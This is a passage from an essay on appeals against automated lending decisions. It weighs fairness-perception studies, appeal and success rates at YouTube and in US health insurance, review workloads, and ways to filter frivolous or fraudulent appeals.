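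Mireia Yurrita and colleagues, in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), gave 267 people a scenario about loan approval. They varied whether applicants got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the decision and whether applicants could contest it. Explanations made people rate the information they received as fairer, and a chance to contest made them rate the procedure as fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight improved either rating. If a bank spends its whole budget on having someone watch the agent, customers may therefore not see the process as any fairer, although oversight could still prevent mistakes.

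People do seem to care whether a human conducts the review once they ask for one. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues had participants choose between review procedures that differed in who conducted the review, how, and how long it took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. Mei's exchange with Alex offers the first two, but a quick result is likely only in the case of the mislabelled retainer.

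An appeal can also fail to improve how people see a decision. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several forms of appeal against automated moderation on social media in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020). None made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, and none made people feel more in control. Many participants used their appeals to criticize the aims of moderation or the use of automation, as well as the decision about their post. A form that accepts only corrections to the record would exclude those complaints and Mei's objection to the 90-day rule.

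All three studies measured what people thought of a procedure rather than what they would do. In 2026, researchers at University College Dublin found that explaining how a court's AI works raised people's trust in it and lowered their intention to appeal.

A general account of how a system works is the same for everyone, so a person can't learn from it whether the system got her case wrong. It will most likely make people a little more trusting, whether their cases are strong or weak. If some of them then give up their appeals, a court or a bank could present this as a benefit, since people who understand a decision may accept it and save themselves months of worry over a hopeless case. That would be a good result if the people who gave up were the ones with weak cases, but a general account doesn't help people work out which kind they have.

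Suppose a bank refuses 900 people correctly and 100 wrongly, and half of each group would appeal. If a reassuring page about the agent deters a fifth of the would-be appellants in each group, the bank receives 90 fewer unfounded appeals and 10 fewer justified ones.

| What people receive | Wrongly refused who appeal | Rightly refused who appeal |
|---|---|---|
| A bare refusal | 50 of 100 | 450 of 900 |
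| The refusal and a general account of the agent | 40 of 100 | 360 of 900 |
| The premise behind their own refusal | perhaps 80 of 100 | perhaps 200 of 900 |

The figures for showing people their own premise are guesses about what a good notice would do, and they are the ones a bank should try to measure. Staff could recheck a random sample of all refusals, including those that were not appealed, and then see which customers had appealed. The Dublin finding concerns intentions and a court, so it may not carry over to loans. It is still a reason for operators not to count a fall in appeals as a success, since an explanation could reduce appeals by reassuring people it should have alerted.

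### How many people appeal, and how many win

Few people challenge automated decisions, even when they can do it through a form on a website. YouTube's Content ID system compares videos with a library of copyrighted material and makes claims against those that match. According to YouTube's transparency report, the system made about 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of them, or about 0.5%, and won 60% of those disputes. They may have won some of these by default, because a claim lapses if the copyright owner doesn't respond.

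American health insurance shows the same pattern with more at stake. The health research organisation KFF found that private insurers in the Medicare programme for older people refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. In plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace, people appealed against fewer than 1% of refused claims that year, and insurers upheld the refusal in 56% of appeals. People rather than software made some of these decisions, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a lending agent's customers would do.

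The success rate of Medicare appeals, about 80%, is not a reliable estimate of how many refusals were wrong. People who appeal tend to have better cases than people who don't, and a doctor may send a missing test result with the appeal, in which case the first decision was reasonable on the evidence available. The figures do support a lower estimate. Of all the refusals, 11.7% were appealed and 81.7% of those were overturned, which is about 9.6% of the total, or roughly 300,000 in a year. Nobody knows how many of the roughly 2.8 million unchallenged refusals would have failed on appeal.

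A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a bank's lending agent works well. An appeal procedure alone will also leave most mistakes uncorrected, which is another reason to search for similar cases after each successful challenge.

### The cost of review, and people who abuse it

Low appeal rates at least keep the review workload manageable. If a bank refuses 20,000 loans a year and 5% of those customers object, it has 1,000 cases. If they were all like the dispute over the mislabelled retainer and took half an hour each, reviewing them would take 500 hours, or about a third of one employee's working year. A disputed rule takes longer the first time, because somebody has to find or write the reason for it. But the bank can then give the same reason to every customer who asks, so later objections to the 90-day rule take very little time unless they raise a new point.

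A good notice could raise these costs by prompting more people to object. AI could raise them further, since a customer's own agent can write a fluent ten-page appeal against every refusal at almost no cost to her. Charging a fee would deter people who can't afford it, including some with excellent cases. Asking each customer to identify the premise she disputes and attach one piece of evidence seems a better filter, provided the bank has told her the premise. If she objects to a rule, the bank should ask for a reason instead of evidence, because no document can prove that a rule is unfair.

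American credit reporting law offers a possible safeguard against overuse of such filters. A credit bureau may refuse to investigate a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous, but within five business days it must tell the person why and what information it would need. Without a similar duty, a finding that an appeal is frivolous could become another conclusion that the customer never hears about.

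Outright fraud is a more serious worry. Once Mei knows about the 90-day rule, she could ask her client to sign a new contract with a longer notice period. If the client means to honour it, her income has become more secure in the way the bank wanted, and the bank should be glad to lend to her. The new contract is worthless, though, if the client is a friend who will sign anything. Keeping the rule secret would make the fraud harder, but the bank would then refuse honest freelancers who could have met the condition. Alex can instead ring the client and check that the payments come from a real business, which he would have to do for a large loan anyway.
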